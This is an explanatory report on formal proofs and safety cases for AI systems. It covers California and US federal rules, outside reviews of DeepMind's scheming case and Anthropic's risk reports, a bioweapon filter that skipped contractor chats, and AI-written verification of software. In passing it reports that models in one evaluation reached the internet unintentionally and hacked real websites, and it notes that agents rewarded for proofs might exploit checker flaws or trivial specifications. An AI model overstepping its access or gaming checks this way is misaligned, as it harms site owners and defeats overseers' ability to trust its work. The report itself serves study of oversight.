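ARIA now pays teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs of its most important properties. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system. This is useful because attackers can look for dangers that the specification left out. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power stations, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. DARPA's HACMS program encouraged him, and he hoped AI would make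 such work cheaper.

The change of plan supports the critics on competition and timing. The people running the programme concluded that they could not get the world to agree on gatekeepers soon enough, and that powerful AI would reach the public without gatekeepers. The change is poor evidence about whether gatekeepers work, because ARIA never awarded the £18 million and canceled the phase that would have tested the idea on physical systems at a larger scale. Some early projects did make progress. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built models of how it works, though this is still far from having an AI control the supply of drugs under a guarantee.

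Ammann also still supports the technical idea. Her thesis describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, like the one at the dam, which she expects to be achievable once the tools improve. She lists some of the problems that critics raised as unsolved, including how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question. The new plan relies more on AI itself behaving well. People would not have to trust the AI's proofs blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that the AI's usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and on whether the best models remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

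Cybersecurity avoids many of the earlier objections because software is much easier to describe mathematically than a human body. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, though he does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software also has an advantage over gatekeepers because it does not depend on rival AI developers agreeing to use it. A water company that installs a verified firewall gets the protection even if the attacker's AI comes from a developer who has never used formal proof.

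## What frontier AI developers are asked to show today

Developers don't have to prove anything formally before releasing frontier models, the most capable general AI models. California makes developers of these models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The US government asks to see new models before release, and in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models. Some developers also publish long written arguments that their models are safe enough, and outside reviewers have begun to check these arguments.

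### From assurance to disclosure in California

California once considered asking for something closer to a guarantee. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability such as helping someone create a weapon that could kill many people. A developer that could make this determination would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

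The wording then became weaker.

| Version | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Make a "positive safety determination" or accept further duties |
| SB 1047, summer 2024 | Adopt a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
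| SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose risk assessments |

Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Critics overstated the demand when they objected that nobody could give such assurance about a general model because its developer cannot foresee every use or every change others might make to it. But there was no accepted test for when a developer had enough evidence, and until August the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

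"Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law, where courts ask what a sensible company would have done in the same position. A company could meet that standard and still release a model that caused a disaster. Between its first and last versions, SB 1047 shifted its focus from what a model could do to mostly how its developer behaved.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether developers could have met the standard.

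A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a weak framework can still comply by following it.

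### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a license. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

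Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to see a government request as optional. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers and the public have no published standard for what evidence is enough.

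### How a safety case is built

Developers have more freedom when they write a safety case, which replaced required proof in British defence software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false, evidence, which consists of trustworthy facts such as test results, and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

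Suppose a hospital wants patients to be able to ask a chatbot about their treatment. Its safety case might include these two claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot never shows a patient someone else's records | It can't show records it never receives, and the software gives it only the records of the patient who has logged in | A proof about the software that fetches records |
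| Fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous | The test questions resemble those that patients ask, so the failure rate should be similar in use | 3,000 test questions with no dangerous answer |

A reviewer might ask whether the developer trained the chatbot on patients' records. If so, the chatbot could reveal them without fetching anything, and a better proof about the software would not help because the fault would be in the argument. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. A good safety case answers each defeater or explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

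The second claim follows from the 3/*r* rule, at 95% confidence. But if patients ask 100,000 questions a day, the claim still allows almost 100 dangerous answers in that day.

Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases from aviation or nuclear power transfer badly to AI. Engineers design a reactor's protection system to a specification and list its hazards in advance, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Developers often have no correct answer to test against, so they claim that the model is no worse than some existing system, which may itself be uncertified. The customer may also have no control over the supplier's updates to the model. If the supplier updated the hospital's model, the 3,000 answers would describe a model no longer in use, but the proof would still hold because it doesn't depend on the model.

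Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument for a frontier model. Its section on misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intended, rests on eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. Mowshowitz disputes the latter claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely, but a company prepares for the routes it has listed, so this is little evidence about the routes it has missed. An incomplete specification has a similar problem, except that in a safety case the developer at least has to defend its list.

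### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both great skill at concealment and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The argument depends heavily on showing that both are necessary, because a model could still cause such harm without an ability it didn't need.

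Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it without much help from DeepMind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to make those tests public. But they found that important parts of the case were undefined:

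- DeepMind did not say what counted as "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
- It was unclear whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it.
- "Internal deployment" could have meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

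The reviewers also disputed the claim that an AI would need great skill at concealment to cause harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. Software errors have caused large losses without any concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

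The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents hurt DeepMind's case less than they first appear to. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold, and neither accident significantly harmed humanity, which is how DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike accident shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage without anyone hiding it, so DeepMind needed to explain why an AI could not make such a change.

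The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model performed on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind also gave no date or event after which the case would expire, although developers work hard to improve some of the same abilities to make their products more useful.

Barrett and colleagues applied the standards they would expect for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind intended only research. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. In a review that took about four person-months, they found problems that more testing of the same kind would not have fixed. But the review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, too late to affect that release.

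### METR and the factor of two

Anthropic has given outsiders more access. Its risk reports cover the danger that AI will speed up AI research, which could leave people less time to notice and correct problems. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on this danger in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported, since the model's release, that it had automated a key field. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

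A larger dispute followed the August report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.)

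*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

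In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the acceleration threshold of 2. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the acceleration than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was, which readers most needed to know.

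On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to Brinsa, the estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. The study included newer models, so it does not by itself show that the August figure was wrong. But the threshold is hard to use because these measurements are too rough to show whether progress is just above or just below 2. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models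 rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

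### The filter that contractors bypassed

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on exchanges with contractors, which totaled 133 million, or roughly 400,000 a day.

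Testing a filter on dangerous requests shows how many it recognizes, but not whether every request reaches it. Suppose one in a million of the roughly 133 million exchanges that bypassed the filter was dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of dangerous exchanges would have let one or two of those 133 through if it had been running. Without it, all 133 would have got through, and improving the filter to 99.9% would have made no difference. The lapse doesn't show that anyone came close to making a weapon, because contractors are probably less likely than the public to want one and a model may refuse to help even without a filter.

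A second failure also involved the software around a model. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only later, in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### Who approves the evidence

The filters are a good argument for accepting evidence other than formal proof. Nobody can write a formal specification that identifies exactly the requests that would help someone build a biological weapon, so a rule that accepted only proof would give a developer no credit for stopping most of them. Developers can also revise a written argument quickly. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. A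 safety case can therefore cover every release, including parts of the system that no proof could address.

But the developer usually decides whether its own case is good enough. Anthropic wrote the threshold for accelerated research, measured its own progress against that threshold and chose which evidence to publish. It had also changed the threshold's definition since its previous report. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. That is some reassurance, but it depends more on the companies' judgment than on their rules. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

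The evidence supports the complaint that developers approve their own models. Outside reviewers found weaknesses at both companies, but only after the models were in use. As the customer, Britain's Ministry of Defence could refuse a weak safety case. Nobody has quite that role for frontier models. The federal government can block a release but has not published its standard. California's published rules mainly require disclosure.

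Requiring proof would not solve this on its own, because a developer that wrote its own specification could choose one that was easy to satisfy. Someone else would still have to judge whether the proved property mattered.

Giving an outsider that power would take time. METR's work on research acceleration lasted from August 12 to October 29, and the review of DeepMind's case took about as long. A company that releases a model every two months would have a newer one ready before a three-month review of the last one ended. A faster review might not be thorough. In the later paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that under pressure to release quickly, and with AI writing some of the documents, a polished safety case may no longer show that the people making the decision understand the system.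 Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

### Parts of a deployment that could carry a proof now

Some claims in a frontier safety case are about ordinary software, which engineers already know how to verify. Amazon's authorization engine and the seL4 kernel are precedents for verifying the claims in the first and third rows below.

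| Part | What a proof could show | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only approved users and programs can reach the model and its tools | Whether an approved user is honest |
| Routing | Every reply passes through the filter before it leaves | Whether the filter recognizes a dangerous reply |
| Isolation | Software running inside a test environment can't reach the internet | Whether the hardware and network match their description |
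| Version control | A server loads only a model with a valid signature | Whether the signed model is safe |

None of these proofs requires anyone to explain the model's parameters or to predict its effects on the world, which a gatekeeper's proof would require. They can also remain valid when the model changes, as the proof about the hospital's records did.

For routing, engineers could write the system so that only one small component can send replies, and prove that this component always runs the filter first. Replies from a new service for contractors would then have to go through the filter too. To exempt contractors, the company would have to write the exemption into the specification, where a reviewer could question it.

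A check that took much less work might also have caught the contractor failure. Each day, a program could send a harmless test message that should be blocked by the filter through every known route, and raise an alarm if a reply came back. The proof would be more useful for routes that nobody had remembered to test. The daily test could also reveal that the running system was not the one in the proof, so both would be worth having.

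Businesses that build products on frontier models could use such proofs in their own safety cases. Barrett and colleagues note in their later paper that these businesses would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not supply one. SB 53 can already make a narrower promise binding. If a developer promised in its published framework to prove its access controls correct before each release, the California law would require it to do so.

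## Proofs written by AI: costs and errors in 2026

Engineers could have proved parts of a frontier model's access controls correct years ago, but few companies would have paid for the work. The first proof of the seL4 microkernel took 20.5 person-years, and not many people had the skills to do it. AI systems can now write such proofs. If they do so cheaply and well, the objection that requiring proof is too expensive and slow becomes much weaker.

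The best evidence comes from a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

### Turning a test into a theorem

A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, someone writes an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library being tested. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem reused 239 of these entry points, but Claude had to prove that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that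 a programmer writes into the code). A fuzz test can try only a minute fraction of these inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Suppose a library copies each message's text into a 64-byte space after checking that the text fits. If a message starts with a certain four-byte code, the library also adds four bytes. The copy overflows only if the message starts with that code and has 61 to 64 bytes of text. A purely random input starts with the code about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzz tests improve on those odds by building on inputs that reached new parts of the program, but they can still miss the combination.

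Claude has to show that the copy always fits. For ordinary messages this is easy, because the program has already checked the length. For messages with the code, Claude would need to show that the length plus four is at most 64, which is false when the length is 64. Claude finds the bug from this failed step, changes the check to allow for the extra four bytes, and then completes the proof.

A bad patch could also make the statement true. For example, if Claude changed the library to reject every message, the library would never crash. So someone still has to review each patch or test that the library does its normal job. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, which don't have this problem. It is also publishing the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove.

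Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) for Rocq, a theorem prover whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Even cJSON, a small library for reading a common data format, needed about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, while seL4's proofs use just over a hundred and establish a much stronger property. Claude's proofs are longer partly because it reasoned about individual machine instructions. Their length matters little to a user, since the kernel checks them, and the whole project took only a few weeks.

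### What the 239 proofs leave out

The bugs found are the hardest result to dispute. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anyone can confirm such a bug by running the program, without trusting the proof.

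The guarantees are narrower. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real one. They also cover only the code that can be reached from the entry points, and each library has only about two. A user who runs libexpat on an ordinary laptop benefits from the patch, but the theorem is about a different compiled program. It is still some evidence about the laptop's version, because both are compiled from the same source code, where many memory errors originate.

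Working on compiled programs partly makes up for this. The first proof of seL4 had to assume that the compiler was correct, but these proofs don't, and the same method works for any programming language.

Others are already working on similar proofs for ordinary computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of a program on x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. The program uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux, which is far more complicated than the library in Anthropic's project. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the glibc version used on the test machine, against 14 in the simpler library compiled for RISC-V. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 started in mid-September and published this first result six weeks later.

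The theorem depends on many assumptions, including that the processor matches the one in the test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while starting up. This is far from a guarantee about a normal server, but getting this far in six weeks is very fast.

A program can also give wrong answers without crashing. Assertions catch some of these errors, and Anthropic attempted stronger proofs in a few cases. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the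 real Python, much as Amazon had compared its new authorization engine with the old one. The outputs agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

### A proof about Signal's secrets

Google DeepMind chose a harder property and a single product. Signal is an encrypted messaging app, and its code library, libsignal, sets up the secret keys for each conversation and keeps changing them. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs of several promises that the library makes:

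- A stolen key does not reveal earlier messages.
- Once an attacker loses access to a device, later messages become secret again.
- Nobody can impersonate either person in the conversation.
- The exchange that starts a conversation keeps its keys secret.

The proofs cover unmodified library code compiled for the processor family that most phones use, so they are closer to real use than the RISC-V proofs. But they don't cover the whole library. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small program that uses the library for one-to-one conversations. Like all proofs of this type, the proofs also assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

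DeepMind's division of the work may turn out to be as useful as the theorem. An AI agent drafted the specification under human guidance, and people approved it. Other agents then wrote the proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if the kernel of Lean, another theorem prover, checked it against the approved specification, so an agent that could not prove the statement could not substitute an easier one.

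Kohli and Chaudhuri announced over three million lines of proof in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), and the technical report gives about 6.5 million. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. A specialist reviewing 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to check those 26,000 lines. Reading all 6.5 million at the same speed would take more than 30 years.

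### The cost that AI does not remove

Six and a half weeks of review is a small effort for an app with millions of users but a large one for a small company's product. AI has made the proofs easy to produce, so the remaining work is deciding what to prove and checking that the formal statement matches that intent.

How much work AI-written proofs save depends on how the work was previously divided. On New York's Canarsie subway line, an AI that wrote all the proofs would have saved only about a fifth of the formal work. If it had also refined the requirements into code, it would have saved 39%. To save more, it would have had to write the requirements, which AI still does badly.

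The saving can be much larger when the specification is short and the proof is long. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule in the company's blockchain software that requires every transaction the network accepts to be able to pay its fee. In July 2025 engineers proved by hand that a model of the software follows this rule, which took four person-weeks. The company now says it would not be surprised if AI agents did more than 95% of that proof, which would leave about a day of human work. This is a guess about one proof, though Anthropic's results make it easy to believe.

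Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the problem of specification, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests and everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Few other properties are as easy to specify.

Maintenance is the other open question. A proof about compiled code covers one exact file, so even recompiling the same source with a newer compiler may require a new proof. This matters for libraries that change every few weeks. AI should make repeating a proof far cheaper than it was at Darlington, but anyone who requires proof for every release will have to budget for the repeated proofs as well as the first.

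### Specifications that say the wrong thing

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how an AI can prove something false. If 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) is 9 × 5 = 45, but the researchers deliberately gave an AI the wrong answer, 51, and asked it to translate the claim into Lean. The AI translated the claim correctly, except that it made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept.

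If a software specification assumes that a request is both longer than 100 bytes and shorter than 50, every program satisfies it. A human expert might write this by accident, but would probably become suspicious when the proof turned out to be trivial. An AI agent rewarded for finishing the proof has no incentive to check whether the specification is wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers think specifications need experts. But the error rates they collect from other researchers support that view. In one test, Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% of all the statements had the right meaning, so about a third of the accepted ones were wrong. In another test, AI models described real distributed systems in TLA+, a design language that Amazon uses. The descriptions had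 almost perfect grammar but scored only about 46% for agreement with the systems' code. When asked to describe the program Etcd, Claude more or less reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper about the method Etcd uses.

Using a second AI as a reviewer helps only partly. When language models judged AI-written specifications for Rust programs, they missed a quarter of the failures. At that rate, if the first model got 30 of 100 specifications wrong, the reviewer would miss seven or eight of them.

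AI-written formal models can still help find bugs. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Even a mistaken model can point to a real bug, which a programmer can confirm in the code. But if the same model leads to a proof, the programmer has no comparable way to check it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, examines 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, but none of those had Lean code.

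Checking a statement can be hard even for experts. A recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Running the checker can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the author to look at 13 million lines of proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a 96-core machine. A small regulator would face the same trouble checking a supplier's proof.

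### Errors in the tools underneath

Even when the specification is right, an accepted proof can mislead if the checker is wrong. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, had a soundness bug in 2026, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of something false. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, published a postmortem in August.

Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. A human mathematician who found one would probably notice that something was wrong. An AI agent may make thousands of attempts at a proof, and if training has rewarded it for getting proofs accepted, it may exploit a flaw in the checker. Running each important proof through a second checker written by different people is a sensible precaution, since the same flaw is less likely to be in both. Keeping the approved statement in a separate file that the agent can't change, as DeepMind did, guards against the agent altering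 what it is supposed to prove.

A flaw can also be in the software that runs the finished program. In early 2026, ten AI agents built and verified a version of zlib in Lean. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that copied the data without compressing it would also satisfy this theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher set Claude to attack the result, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up when it learned that the code was verified.

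Claude ran 16 fuzz tests in parallel for about 19 hours, completing 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two problems elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A tiny file could specify an enormous data size, and the program would run out of memory trying to allocate that much.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program relies on for basic tasks such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program then wrote far more than 23 bytes into the space. This is the same kind of overflow as in the drug pump. A 156-byte file could trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean up to then.

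The result is good for verification, because all the errors were in the parts without proofs, as they were with seL4. It also supports the decision to verify compiled programs. A compiled Lean program contains the runtime, so a complete proof about the compiled file would have failed at the faulty addition.

### Whether "formally verified" still means much

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification so much cheaper that people would verify far more software. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he thought it did little harm if the AI invented nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that does verification for clients, makes the more ambitious argument that security might no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw.

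In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that the prediction came true and is optimistic about the technology. But he wants people to say which properties of their software they have proved, instead of calling it "formally verified". When a proof took years, researchers had no reason to prove trivial properties, and other experts examined the result closely. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, which is too much for anyone to examine that closely.

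He also thinks a bug report is easier for people to judge than a proof, because the reporter can show the input that causes the bug. A proof is a claim about every input, and a single mistake in the definitions can undo it. Verifying compiled programs reduces what people have to trust, but he thinks the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, which they must still trust, are very large.

Kleppmann is right that the checker rejects invalid proofs, except in rare cases where the checker itself is flawed, as Lean's was. But it doesn't catch errors in the specification, and most of the errors found in 2026 were in specifications or unproved code. Keles therefore has the better argument about what the label means. Anthropic and DeepMind both published the limits of their proofs, as he recommends, but suppliers with weaker results will be less eager to do so.

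Now that AI has made proofs cheaper, a supplier could satisfy a vague proof requirement in an afternoon by proving something trivial. When proofs cost more, a supplier who had to pay for one might as well have proved something useful. A workable rule would have to name the property, the exact program it applies to and the assumptions the supplier may make, and someone other than the supplier would have to approve the specification.

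### Which requirements have become affordable

| What a rule might demand | Where the specification comes from | Affordable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A small, single-threaded library never crashes | Existing fuzz tests | Yes, for developers with access to the best models |
| A program follows a published technical standard | The standard, once someone has formalized it | Often, if the standard is precise |
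| A messaging library keeps its users' secrets | Experts working with AI | For a few widely used products |
| Every reply from an AI model passes through a filter | A short rule about one component | Probably, if the developer isolates that component |
| An application does what its users want | Nobody can write it in full | No |
| A large AI model never gives dangerous answers | Nobody can write it | No |

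These judgments are rough, partly because the largest projects come from companies that own the models they used. An outside firm has to pay for every attempt, including the failed ones. Zellic's progress suggests that smaller companies can do this work too, but Zellic already had experts on its staff. A volunteer who maintains a library may have neither the money nor the expertise.

The fourth row is the most relevant to AI developers, and its rule is short enough for a regulator to read. But the projects at Anthropic and Zellic proved properties of a single program with one thread, while a large AI service runs on many machines at once, so the developer would have to isolate the component that sends replies.

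Cheaper proofs help much less with the last row, because neural network verification is limited and there is no formal definition of a dangerous answer. Even with a definition, the statement to be proved might be false, since people keep finding requests that get around a model's safeguards. When Claude found that a library could crash, it could change a few lines of code and try the proof again. A language model has no such lines to change, and although its developer can retrain it, that alters its behavior in many other ways and still may not make the statement true.
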